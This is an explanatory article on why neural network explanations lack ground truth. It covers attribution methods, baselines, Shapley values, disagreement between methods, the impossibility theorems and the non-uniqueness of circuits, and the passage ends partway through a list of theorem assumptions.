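# Why neural network explanations have no ground truth, and why retrained networks represent the same data differently

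## What is being explained, and what would make an explanation correct?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets them using examples. The trained network can then recognise animals in photographs or continue a piece of text, but usually nobody can say how it does this. The field that tries to find out is called interpretability or explainable AI. In this field, an explanation is a simplified account of why or how a network produces its output, in terms a person can follow.

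Anyone who has the network can read every weight and repeat any experiment on it, but nobody has a list of correct explanations to check a proposed one against. If researchers train the same network a second time, the new copy may also behave just like the old one but differ internally. The first problem is easier to think about with a network small enough to write out in full.

### A network with seven weights

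Suppose the task is to tell whether a photograph shows a dog, and the network receives only two numbers. The input x₁ is 1 if the animal has floppy ears and 0 otherwise. The input x₂ is 1 if a photographer's watermark sits in the corner and 0 otherwise. The network computes two intermediate values and then an output, where 1 means "dog":

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − h₂

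This network has seven weights. Four of them multiply the inputs and all equal 1, one shifts h₂ down by 1, and the last two (1 and −1) combine h₁ and h₂. Units that work in parallel, like h₁ and h₂, form a layer. Their values for a particular photograph are called activations, and the pair (h₁, h₂) is the layer's representation of that photograph.

| Photograph | x₁ | x₂ | Representation (h₁, h₂) | Output |
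|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Floppy ears only | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Watermark only | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 |

Training usually begins with random weights. It then compares the network's output with the right answer for some examples, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. A number called the random seed fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If most of the dog photographs had a watermark, training could plausibly produce a network like the one above, which outputs "dog" for a photograph with a watermark and no dog.

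### Four kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) gives the general form of a common method, which removes a feature and measures how far the output falls: eⱼ = f(x) − f(x without feature j). For the photograph with floppy ears only, the ears score 1 and the watermark scores 0. For the photograph with both cues, the ears score 0, because if the ears are removed the output is still 1. The watermark scores 0 for the same reason. Other methods require the scores to add up to the output, and any such method that gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs will assign a half to each cue. Both calculations are correct, even though one gives each cue 0 and the other gives each a half.

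Learned features are meant to describe what the activations represent. In large networks a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many units instead. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give two criteria for such a pattern. Its activity should predict the presence of a concept, and changing it should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. The usual tool for finding these patterns is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The toy network needs a dictionary of only two items. If they are (1, 0) and (2, 1), each photograph needs at most one of them, and a reader would label them "exactly one cue" and "both cues". But (1, 0) and (1, 1) also rebuild every activation perfectly,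 since (2, 1) is their sum, and the natural labels for these are "at least one cue" and "a second cue". A preference for as few active items as possible favours the first dictionary, but that preference comes from the researcher, since the network's seven weights are the same with either dictionary.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is said to carry out a given behaviour. A well-known example in language models is the induction head, in which two components together continue a repeated pattern. One passes along information about the preceding word, and the other uses it to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the word that followed it a more likely prediction. In the toy network, the path through h₁ alone gives the right output for every photograph with at most one cue, so h₁ is the whole circuit for those photographs. If the photograph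 with both cues is included, the path gives 2 for it, which is wrong, so the circuit must also include h₂.

The most ambitious kind of explanation matches a high-level algorithm to the network. "Output dog if the ears are floppy or there is a watermark" fits all four rows of the table. So does "count the cues and cap the count at one", which is closer to the network's arithmetic because h₁ holds the count and h₂ holds the excess over one. Researchers test such a match by interchange intervention, in which they replace an activation with its value on another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

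### What the weights settle

The term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, where it meant checking a satellite picture by visiting the place it showed. In machine learning it usually means the label, such as "dog", that a person has given a photograph. Any network's answer can be scored against this label, which does not depend on the network. Labels can be wrong, and some are matters of opinion, but they exist before the network answers and everyone can use the same ones.

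Checking an explanation would require an independently known account of why the network gave the output it did. The weights describe the computation completely, but that does not make it understandable. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) have all the weights and elementary operations of an image classifier and can compute any activation, but they still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights. They want a compact explanation. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short list for Go. Lillicrap and Kording report that known methods do not readily compress networks that classify photographs below about 100,000 numbers, and the compressed versions are no more readable than the originals.

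Their pessimism predates the sparse autoencoders that now extract features from models with billions of weights, and they allowed that a readable intermediate language might be found. But the distinction they draw still holds. A full printout of the weights is accurate but explains nothing, and a useful explanation has to leave things out. The weights rule out many explanations. For example, running the toy network once disproves the claim that it ignores watermarks. But the weights don't determine which details to drop, which units to group, or whether to describe the computation as an "or" or as counting.

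It is an open question whether some further principle could fix this. Barez and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether explanations of internal mechanisms have an objective ground truth, and they point out that calling a feature a "borzoi detector" may partly reflect a human choice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also leaves open whether researchers should look for a single correct way to divide a network into parts.

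### What makes it a dog, and what makes the network output "dog"

People use "ground truth" for two different things when they talk about explanations. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who build artificial test cases, separate them. The first is which features are responsible for the label in the world, through the process that generated the data. The second is which features influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned anything sensible. In the toy example, watermarks have nothing to do with being a dog, so their importance in the first sense is zero, but they influence the model's prediction exactly as much as ears do. The network gives watermarks and ears the same representation, (1, 0).

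Real classifiers do this too. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two systems on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural design that summarises small image patches statistically. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector system. But about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag, and the Fisher vector system relied on it. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the system no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output.

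Hans, the horse named in the title, lived in Berlin in the early 1900s and seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. Oskar Pfungst investigated and showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse had been reading the questioner's posture. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the two horse stories to argue that a correct answer carries no information about how it was produced. That seems right for answers given under the usual conditions, but changing the conditions exposed both Hans and the Fisher vector system.

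Neural networks have this problem too. In the same study, the network used the padding at the edges of aeroplane pictures, which was mostly plain blue sky. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, added random strings of characters to 998 photographs and measured how the outputs of 20 widely used networks responded. Latin letters mostly raised the outputs for classes obviously connected to text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters raised "carton", a link that was already known, but also "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In one network, GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to Chinese characters. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes an extreme case, a classifier for horses and zebras that had learned only the watermark. Its accuracy was 100% on the test set with watermarks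 and 50% on clean pictures, all of which it labelled "horse".

Keeping the two references apart when judging an explanation method is harder than it looks. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the confounded condition, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures carried a translucent watermark. In the balanced condition half of each did, and in the third none did. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random dog picture above a random cat picture, so 0.5 is guessing. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on test pictures watermarked in the same proportions as their training pictures, but only 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks stayed at about 0.89 throughout. So the confounded networks relied on the watermark as a sign of "dog", and the balanced ones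 did not.

Clark and colleagues then ran five attribution methods on all the networks, and the methods highlighted the watermark every time. The presence of a mark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether the mark had been informative during training explained at most 3%. This suggests that heat maps (attribution scores drawn over the picture) are a poor way to find shortcuts. It also casts some doubt on the horse example, where a heat map first drew attention to the tag. The cutting and pasting is much better evidence than the map. Still, in that earlier study the neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, so the maps did distinguish between the two systems, though the researchers had used a different variant of the method on each.

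Whether the highlighted watermarks were errors depends on the standard. Clark and colleagues require an important feature to carry information about the label, which is a requirement on the data. But processing a watermark may still be useful to a network trained on balanced pictures, because the network can then subtract the mark from the fur underneath. Even the networks trained without watermarks dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced test pictures, so the marks did affect their outputs somewhat. By the model-side standard, then, a watermark in those maps need not be a mistake. People wanted to know whether a network relies on the mark as a sign of "dog", and the experiment does establish that the maps hardly distinguish a network that does from one that does not.

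### Faithful and convincing

The standard terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does to reach its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model's answer is correct. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts a definition by Camburu that distinguishes faithfulness from giving a correct argument for the task. For example, an explanation might give excellent reasons for calling an animal a dog but misdescribe how the network reached that answer.

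Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations. Its output will resemble what people write, but nothing guarantees that it reflects the decision it is supposed to explain. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend along with a convincing but false explanation of where the prediction came from, which may well be worse than no explanation.

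A popular way to score explanations is to have people mark the pixels or words that justify the label and then measure the overlap. For the Fisher vector system, the annotators outline the horse. A heat map that points to the copyright tag then scores close to zero, although the cut-and-paste tests support it, and a misleading map that covers the horse scores very well. The same outline happens to work for the neural network, because that network does rely on the horse. The annotation records what people think settles the label, which matches what the model uses only if the model has learned the same thing. An evaluator cannot assume this without already knowing what the explanation was meant to reveal.

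Jacovi and Goldberg therefore oppose using human ratings or human-provided labels to test faithfulness. They argue that if people could judge whether an explanation fits the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Taken literally, this is a little too strong, since Lapuschkin and colleagues learned a good deal about a system they had not understood. But they did so by experimenting on the system, and asking people to rate its heat maps would not have taught them this.

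Measuring whether explanations help users doesn't show whether they are correct, because a false explanation can also help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions that come with the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be false as a claim about what the model relied on.

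They also doubt that any explanation can be completely faithful, because a simplification loses information and will be wrong for some input. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model or range of inputs. This is easy to measure in the toy network, where the circuit consisting of h₁ alone is right for three out of four photographs. Nobody can test every possible input to a real image classifier, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) counts the lack of accepted measures of faithfulness among the field's main problems.

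## Why can explanations of one prediction not be checked against a reference?

Feature attributions look as if they should be easy to check, because anyone can rerun the network as often as they like. Yet the developers of SmoothGrad, a popular method from 2017, wrote that "there is no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation" of their heat maps, and they compared the maps by eye. Nobody had evaluated the earlier methods of the same kind quantitatively either, according to Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*

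The question "How much did this feature contribute?" is incomplete until someone decides what "contribute" means and, for most methods, what it means for a feature to be absent. Even a function with a single multiplication has this problem, so the size of modern networks isn't the main obstacle.

### One multiplication, several correct answers

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). Unlike the toy dog classifier, which needed only one of its two cues, this function needs both inputs. How much did each input contribute to the output?

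Contribution could mean sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. The gradient measures this. For this function, the gradient is (x₂, x₁), so both features score 1 at (1, 1).

A feature's importance could also mean how much the output would drop without it. The function needs a value for every feature, so someone has to choose a baseline, an input whose values stand for "absent". With the baseline (0, 0), removing x₁ gives f(0, 1) = 0, a drop of 1, and removing x₂ also gives a drop of 1. These scores match the gradient (1, 1), but only by coincidence. At the input (2, 3), the gradient is (3, 2), while removal gives (6, 6).

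The removal scores at (1, 1) add up to 2, although the output is only 1 higher than at the baseline. Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a joint payoff among players, avoid this double counting. The calculation starts at the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and averages each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders. From (0, 0), switching x₁ first changes nothing and switching x₂ afterwards adds 1. In the other order, switching x₁ adds the 1, so each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5. From the baseline (1, 0), x₁ already has its actual value, so its Shapley value is 0 and that of x₂ is 1.

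| What "contribution" means | Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change (gradient) | none | 1 | 1 |
| Drop when this feature alone is removed | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Average effect over all orders (Shapley) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average effect over all orders (Shapley) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Every row is correct. The choice between them depends on what the reader wants to know, so knowing everything about f is not enough to pick one.

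Shapley values depend on how one defines the model's output when some features are missing. Supporters often defend them as the only scores that meet a short list of reasonable requirements, such as equal scores for interchangeable features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, accept this theorem but point out that it applies only after someone has chosen that definition. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and in the data the two are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 otherwise. At (1, 1), filling in missing features from random examples gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0. Another method averages the output over only the examples that match the features present. Because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1 in the data, this method gives each feature a score of 0.25, even though the model ignores x₂.

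Sundararajan and Najmi examined a real diabetes model that used only three of its ten features, and found that the matching approach gave the seven unused ones nonzero scores. These scores would badly mislead someone checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature, but they seem to be the right answer for someone who wants to know what a feature reveals about the likely output.

Even with a fixed baseline and a rule that scores must add up, methods can give different scores. Integrated Gradients, another common method, moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient along the way. For x₁ × x₂, it matches the Shapley values. For x₁ × x₂² at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are still a half each, but Integrated Gradients gives one third to x₁ and two thirds to x₂. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local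 Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the differences between methods to five choices: how to value a set of present features, the reference input, the path from it, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. They think the question of which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed.

### Compared with what?

The baseline is the easiest of these choices to overlook. Even a linear model, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, has no single attribution. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) note in *Carefully choose the baseline* that the obvious attribution for feature i, wᵢxᵢ, is its contribution compared with an input of zero. Compared with another baseline b, its contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ).

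They then showed how much this matters for a neural network trained on climate simulations. The network receives a map of one year's temperatures and estimates the global mean temperature without natural fluctuations such as El Niño. For a simulated map of 2022 it gave 15.4°C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this one prediction with four baselines:

- Compared with a map of zeros, for which the network's output is about 0°C, the important region was a broad band between 55°S and 55°N, plus parts of Antarctica.
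- Compared with the average map for 1850–1880 (14.1°C), the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific stood out.
- Compared with 2025 (15.7°C), the scores were small and had to add up to −0.3°C. The northern Pacific and Southern Ocean mattered most.
- Compared with the average for 2070–2100 (18°C), most of the globe had negative scores.

The Himalayas therefore matter a lot in explaining why the network gives 2022 a higher value than the nineteenth century, but not especially in explaining why its output isn't zero. Mamalakis and colleagues used two methods, Integrated Gradients and an approximation to Shapley values, which produced almost identical maps for any given baseline. They suspect this is because the network was small and the task nearly linear.

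Some methods have a baseline built in, so users may not know they have chosen one. For example, multiplying the gradient by the input amounts to comparing the input with zero, so any feature whose value is zero gets a score of zero. If black pixels have the value zero, the method always scores them as unimportant, even in a picture of a black dog.

Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that classifiers need only one baseline, an input that carries no information about any class, but several inputs could fit that description, including a black image, a blurred image and random noise. As *FRInGe* (2026) recounts, earlier researchers argued that baselines encode different notions of "missingness", and a common response is to average over many baselines drawn from the data. Averaging makes the scores more stable, but it limits the explanation to why this input differs from typical ones, and someone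 still has to decide which population counts as typical. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of baseline can even change which attribution method scores best in an evaluation.

### Disagreement on real models

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gave this problem its usual name. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets, including COMPAS, which contains records on criminal defendants with seven features each. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. When they asked practitioners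 how they would resolve such conflicts, 86% of the responses amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or not knowing.

Some pairs of methods did agree consistently. On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients. But the plain gradient disagreed with Integrated Gradients. One would expect this if the methods measure different things, since the gradient and SmoothGrad both measure sensitivity, while the other two compare the output with a baseline. Krishna and colleagues suggested instead that complex models make "the true explanation" harder to find, so that methods go wrong in different ways.

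Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reproduced the COMPAS result and argued for the first account. In one simulation, they added a feature with an average value of 2 directly to the output. Its average score should be about 2 if the baseline is zero and about 0 if the baseline is the feature's average. Its gradient was close to 1 throughout. When they rescaled the inputs so that their average was zero, most of the methods that try to divide the output among the features closely tracked the true effects.

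This is good evidence that baselines cause much of the disagreement, but they probably don't cause all of it. The simulated features never interacted and were not correlated. In the product example the features do interact, and removal and Shapley values differ even though both use the baseline (0, 0). *GRANITE* (2026) names both interactions and correlated features as main sources of disagreement. It proposes splitting the inputs into regions and explaining each region separately, which makes the methods agree in its illustrative example.

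Explanation methods still often disagree in newer studies. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) applied four methods to one network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. The gradient ranked family history of diabetes as the most important feature, while SHAP, a widely used family of approximations to Shapley values, ranked blood glucose first. SHAP also counted the patient's body mass index of 31.3 as evidence against diabetes. Integrated Gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes, as did LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered inputs. Changing the baseline alone could reverse the sign, because 31.3 is high compared with zero but may be low compared with the other patients.

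*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (1 is perfect agreement). Eight features are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. But LIME's most important feature was only eleventh for SHAP, so someone telling an applicant the main reason for a refusal would give a different reason depending on the method used.

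Language models have the same problem. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) measured whether Llama models relied on the same words of a question when answering it and when explaining the answer. For the larger model on a set of common-sense questions, the average correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a version of Integrated Gradients. Admoni and colleagues trained the models to score higher, but the improvement did not carry over from one attribution method to the other.

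### What an attribution leaves open

People usually want to draw a conclusion from the scores, for example that raising an applicant's credit score would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods can't support such conclusions in general. The theorem covers any method with two properties:

- It is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
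- It is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as whether the output rises or falls when one feature moves slightly. The user may apply any decision rule, including a random one. Let sensitivity be the probability of answering "falls" when the output falls, and specificity the probability of not answering "falls" when it rises, each taken for the worst model of its kind. Then

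specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves equality, with 0.5 for both. So no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof builds models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution score. For example, suppose three loan models use only the credit score. The applicant's credit score is 700 and the baseline is 500.

| Model near 700 | Output at 500 | Output at 690 | Output at 700 | Output at 710 | Attribution |
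|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Falling | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

With one feature, completeness means the attribution must equal the output at 700 minus the output at 500, which is 0 for all three models. Changing the output at 500 to 0.4 would make the attribution 0.2 for all three, without affecting anything near 700. In general, we can keep any behaviour near the input and change the model further away until the attribution has any value we want. Linearity extends this to many features, because the other features can have separate functions.

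The attribution is the same for the rising and the falling model, so any rule the user applies to it returns "falls" with the same probability p for both. Sensitivity is then at most p and specificity at most 1 − p.

The argument holds only if the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest and the class of models is flexible enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough if they are built from units like those in the toy classifier.

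A positive score therefore does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival results. That conclusion doesn't follow from the values alone. The theorem doesn't make the scores wrong, however. The loan model's output really is the same at 700 as at 500, and the attribution reports this correctly. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients do meet both requirements here. (A separate result in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does concern incompatible requirements, for ranking correlated features.)

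The theorem concerns the worst case, which training may rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's explanations to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. The image test was rather harsh, because it treated single pixels as features and people normally read heat maps by region, so the failures on tabular data are stronger evidence against the methods.

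### Questions with definite answers

Some facts about a network can still be checked. For example, running the model twice shows whether the output rises when the credit score goes from 700 to 710 and everything else stays the same. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then querying the model directly.

They also worked out the cost for one kind of question. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and knows that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The user tries n random values. If the feature has no effect, this test never raises a false alarm. If it has an effect of at least ε, the test detects it with probability

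1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, so five tries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is feasible for many models, but testing all the pixels of a photograph together would take far more.

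An attribution has a definite answer once someone has fixed the baseline and chosen Shapley values. For a model with few features, a computer can calculate the exact scores by trying every subset. These scores are a reference for faster approximations such as SHAP, and any difference from them is an error in the approximation. But matching them doesn't establish that Shapley values were the right thing to compute. Someone who asks why a network classified a picture as a dog hasn't specified a baseline or a kind of contribution, and has to decide what they want to know before any calculation can help. Chaszczewicz similarly argues that explanation methods aren't reliable when nobody has specified what task they are for.

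In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos in weather research. They used the equations to derive separate references for sensitivity, attribution with a built-in baseline, and attribution with a chosen baseline. They concluded that these groups of methods measure different things and do not approximate one true explanation. The references describe the physics, not the network, so an attribution that is accurate about the network may still differ from its reference because the network has learned something unphysical. Some of the largest mismatches occurred where the network's forecasts were best.

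## Do experiments on a network's internals single out one mechanism?

Gradients and Shapley values depend only on the function a network computes, so they are the same for two networks that compute the same function by different steps. Finding the steps requires examining the network's internals. Researchers can read and overwrite any activation, so one might expect their experiments to rule out all but one account of the steps.

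Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence determines a single answer, exactly or up to differences that don't matter. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of a network's internals are identifiable. They note that researchers routinely write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there could be only one.

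### Two ways to search

Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, while others propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The seven-weight dog network can illustrate both strategies if its last weight is changed from −1 to −2. The output becomes h₁ − 2h₂, and the network computes XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
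|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the circuit-first strategy, a researcher deletes parts of the network, keeps any remainder that still gives the right outputs, and then interprets its parts. Here both h₁ and h₂ have to stay, because h₁ alone gives 2 for the last row and h₂ alone never gives a 1. Since h₁ is positive when at least one input is 1, and h₂ is positive only when both are, the network seems to compute "at least one, but not both".

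In the algorithm-first strategy, the researcher starts with the hypothesis that the network computes "at least one, but not both", and guesses that h₁ holds "at least one" and h₂ holds "both". The researcher tests the guess with interchange interventions, such as running the network on (1, 0) but overwriting h₂ with 1, its value for (1, 1). The same swap in the algorithm makes "both" true, which changes its answer to 0. The network now outputs 1 − 2 = −1, which also counts as 0 if only outputs above 0.5 count as 1. Interchange accuracy is the share of all such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

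For this network, the interchange accuracy is 100%, and both strategies lead to the same account. But trained networks usually have redundant components, which this network lacks.

### An exhaustive search of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each gave the right output for every input without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates. A reading sets a cut-off for each unit, above which its activation counts as 1, and the resulting gates must form a consistent computation. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In the algorithm-first search, they tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network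 with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

The cut-offs explain part of this variety. For a second XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. One unit in its first layer means "not both inputs" if the cut-off is −0.003 and "neither input" if the cut-off is 0.321. Both meanings are possible because the unit's activation takes more than two distinct values, and nothing in the network determines which of them count as "on".

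They count two explanations as incompatible if they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so some of the incompatible explanations are quite similar. In the second network, they tried 56 logical formulas for XOR, and four passed the interchange test, in a total of 12 placements. One formula amounts to "at least one, and not both". Another amounts to "not (both or neither)", which uses the same units with the labels flipped. The other two are longer versions of the same idea, and there are more placements than formulas because the network has duplicate units for some of the steps. So in this network the interchange test came close to finding one algorithm. The differences between the circuit-first readings are harder to dismiss, because "neither input" and "not both inputs" are different claims about what a unit detects.

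As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first numbers are underestimates because the search skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

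Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per layer to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell between one gate and four, then showed no further significant change. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from spare capacity. A language model has far more units than these toy networks but also far more tasks, so these results don't show whether it should have more explanations or fewer.

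They also tested a somewhat larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. They couldn't search the earlier layers, but any working circuit there could continue into any of the 3,209. The whole network therefore has at least that many working circuits if it has any.

### Too little evidence, or too many causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well. Suppose a network copies its input X into two units, A and B, and then feeds them into an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. Whenever X is 1, both A and B are 1.

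A researcher who only records activations will find that A, B and the output are always equal. The output could be a copy of A, a copy of B, "A and B" or "A or B". The recordings are too weak as evidence to choose between these candidates, a problem called underspecification. Two experiments resolve it here. Setting A to 0 while B is 1 leaves the output at 1, which rules out "a copy of A" and "A and B". Setting B to 0 while A is 1 also leaves the output at 1, which rules out "a copy of B", so only "A or B" remains.

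Overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect, is different because it is a fact about the network and not about the evidence. When A and B are both on, switching off either one alone leaves the output unchanged, as in the dog photograph that had both cues. The question of which one produced the output has no single answer, even for someone who knows everything about the gate.

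This is a problem for circuit searches. A common test sets everything outside the proposed circuit to zero and checks whether the output stays the same. In the table below, the first two output columns show the results of that test. The last two show the output when a researcher forces one unit to 1 while X is 0. If a circuit that leaves out a unit is correct, forcing that unit should have no effect.

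| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits pass the common test, and only the circuit with both units also gets the last two columns right.

Real language models have backup routes like this. When researchers disabled parts that seemed important, the model's behaviour barely changed, because other parts compensated. They named this the hydra effect.

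Experiments resolved the underspecification in this example, but when there are more candidate explanations than anyone can test, the usual remedy is to limit which ones are allowed. A 2025 theorem shows how severe the underspecification can be without such a limit.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

In the XOR example, each step of the algorithm corresponded to a single unit. In larger networks the information is usually spread over many units, so researchers first apply a map that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to each variable in the algorithm, swap their values between inputs, and convert the result back into activations. The map has to be reversible, but the definition of a match doesn't limit how complicated the map can be.

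Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- It must be possible to list the inputs one after another, as with strings of text.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activations of that layer lead to that output.
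- The layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

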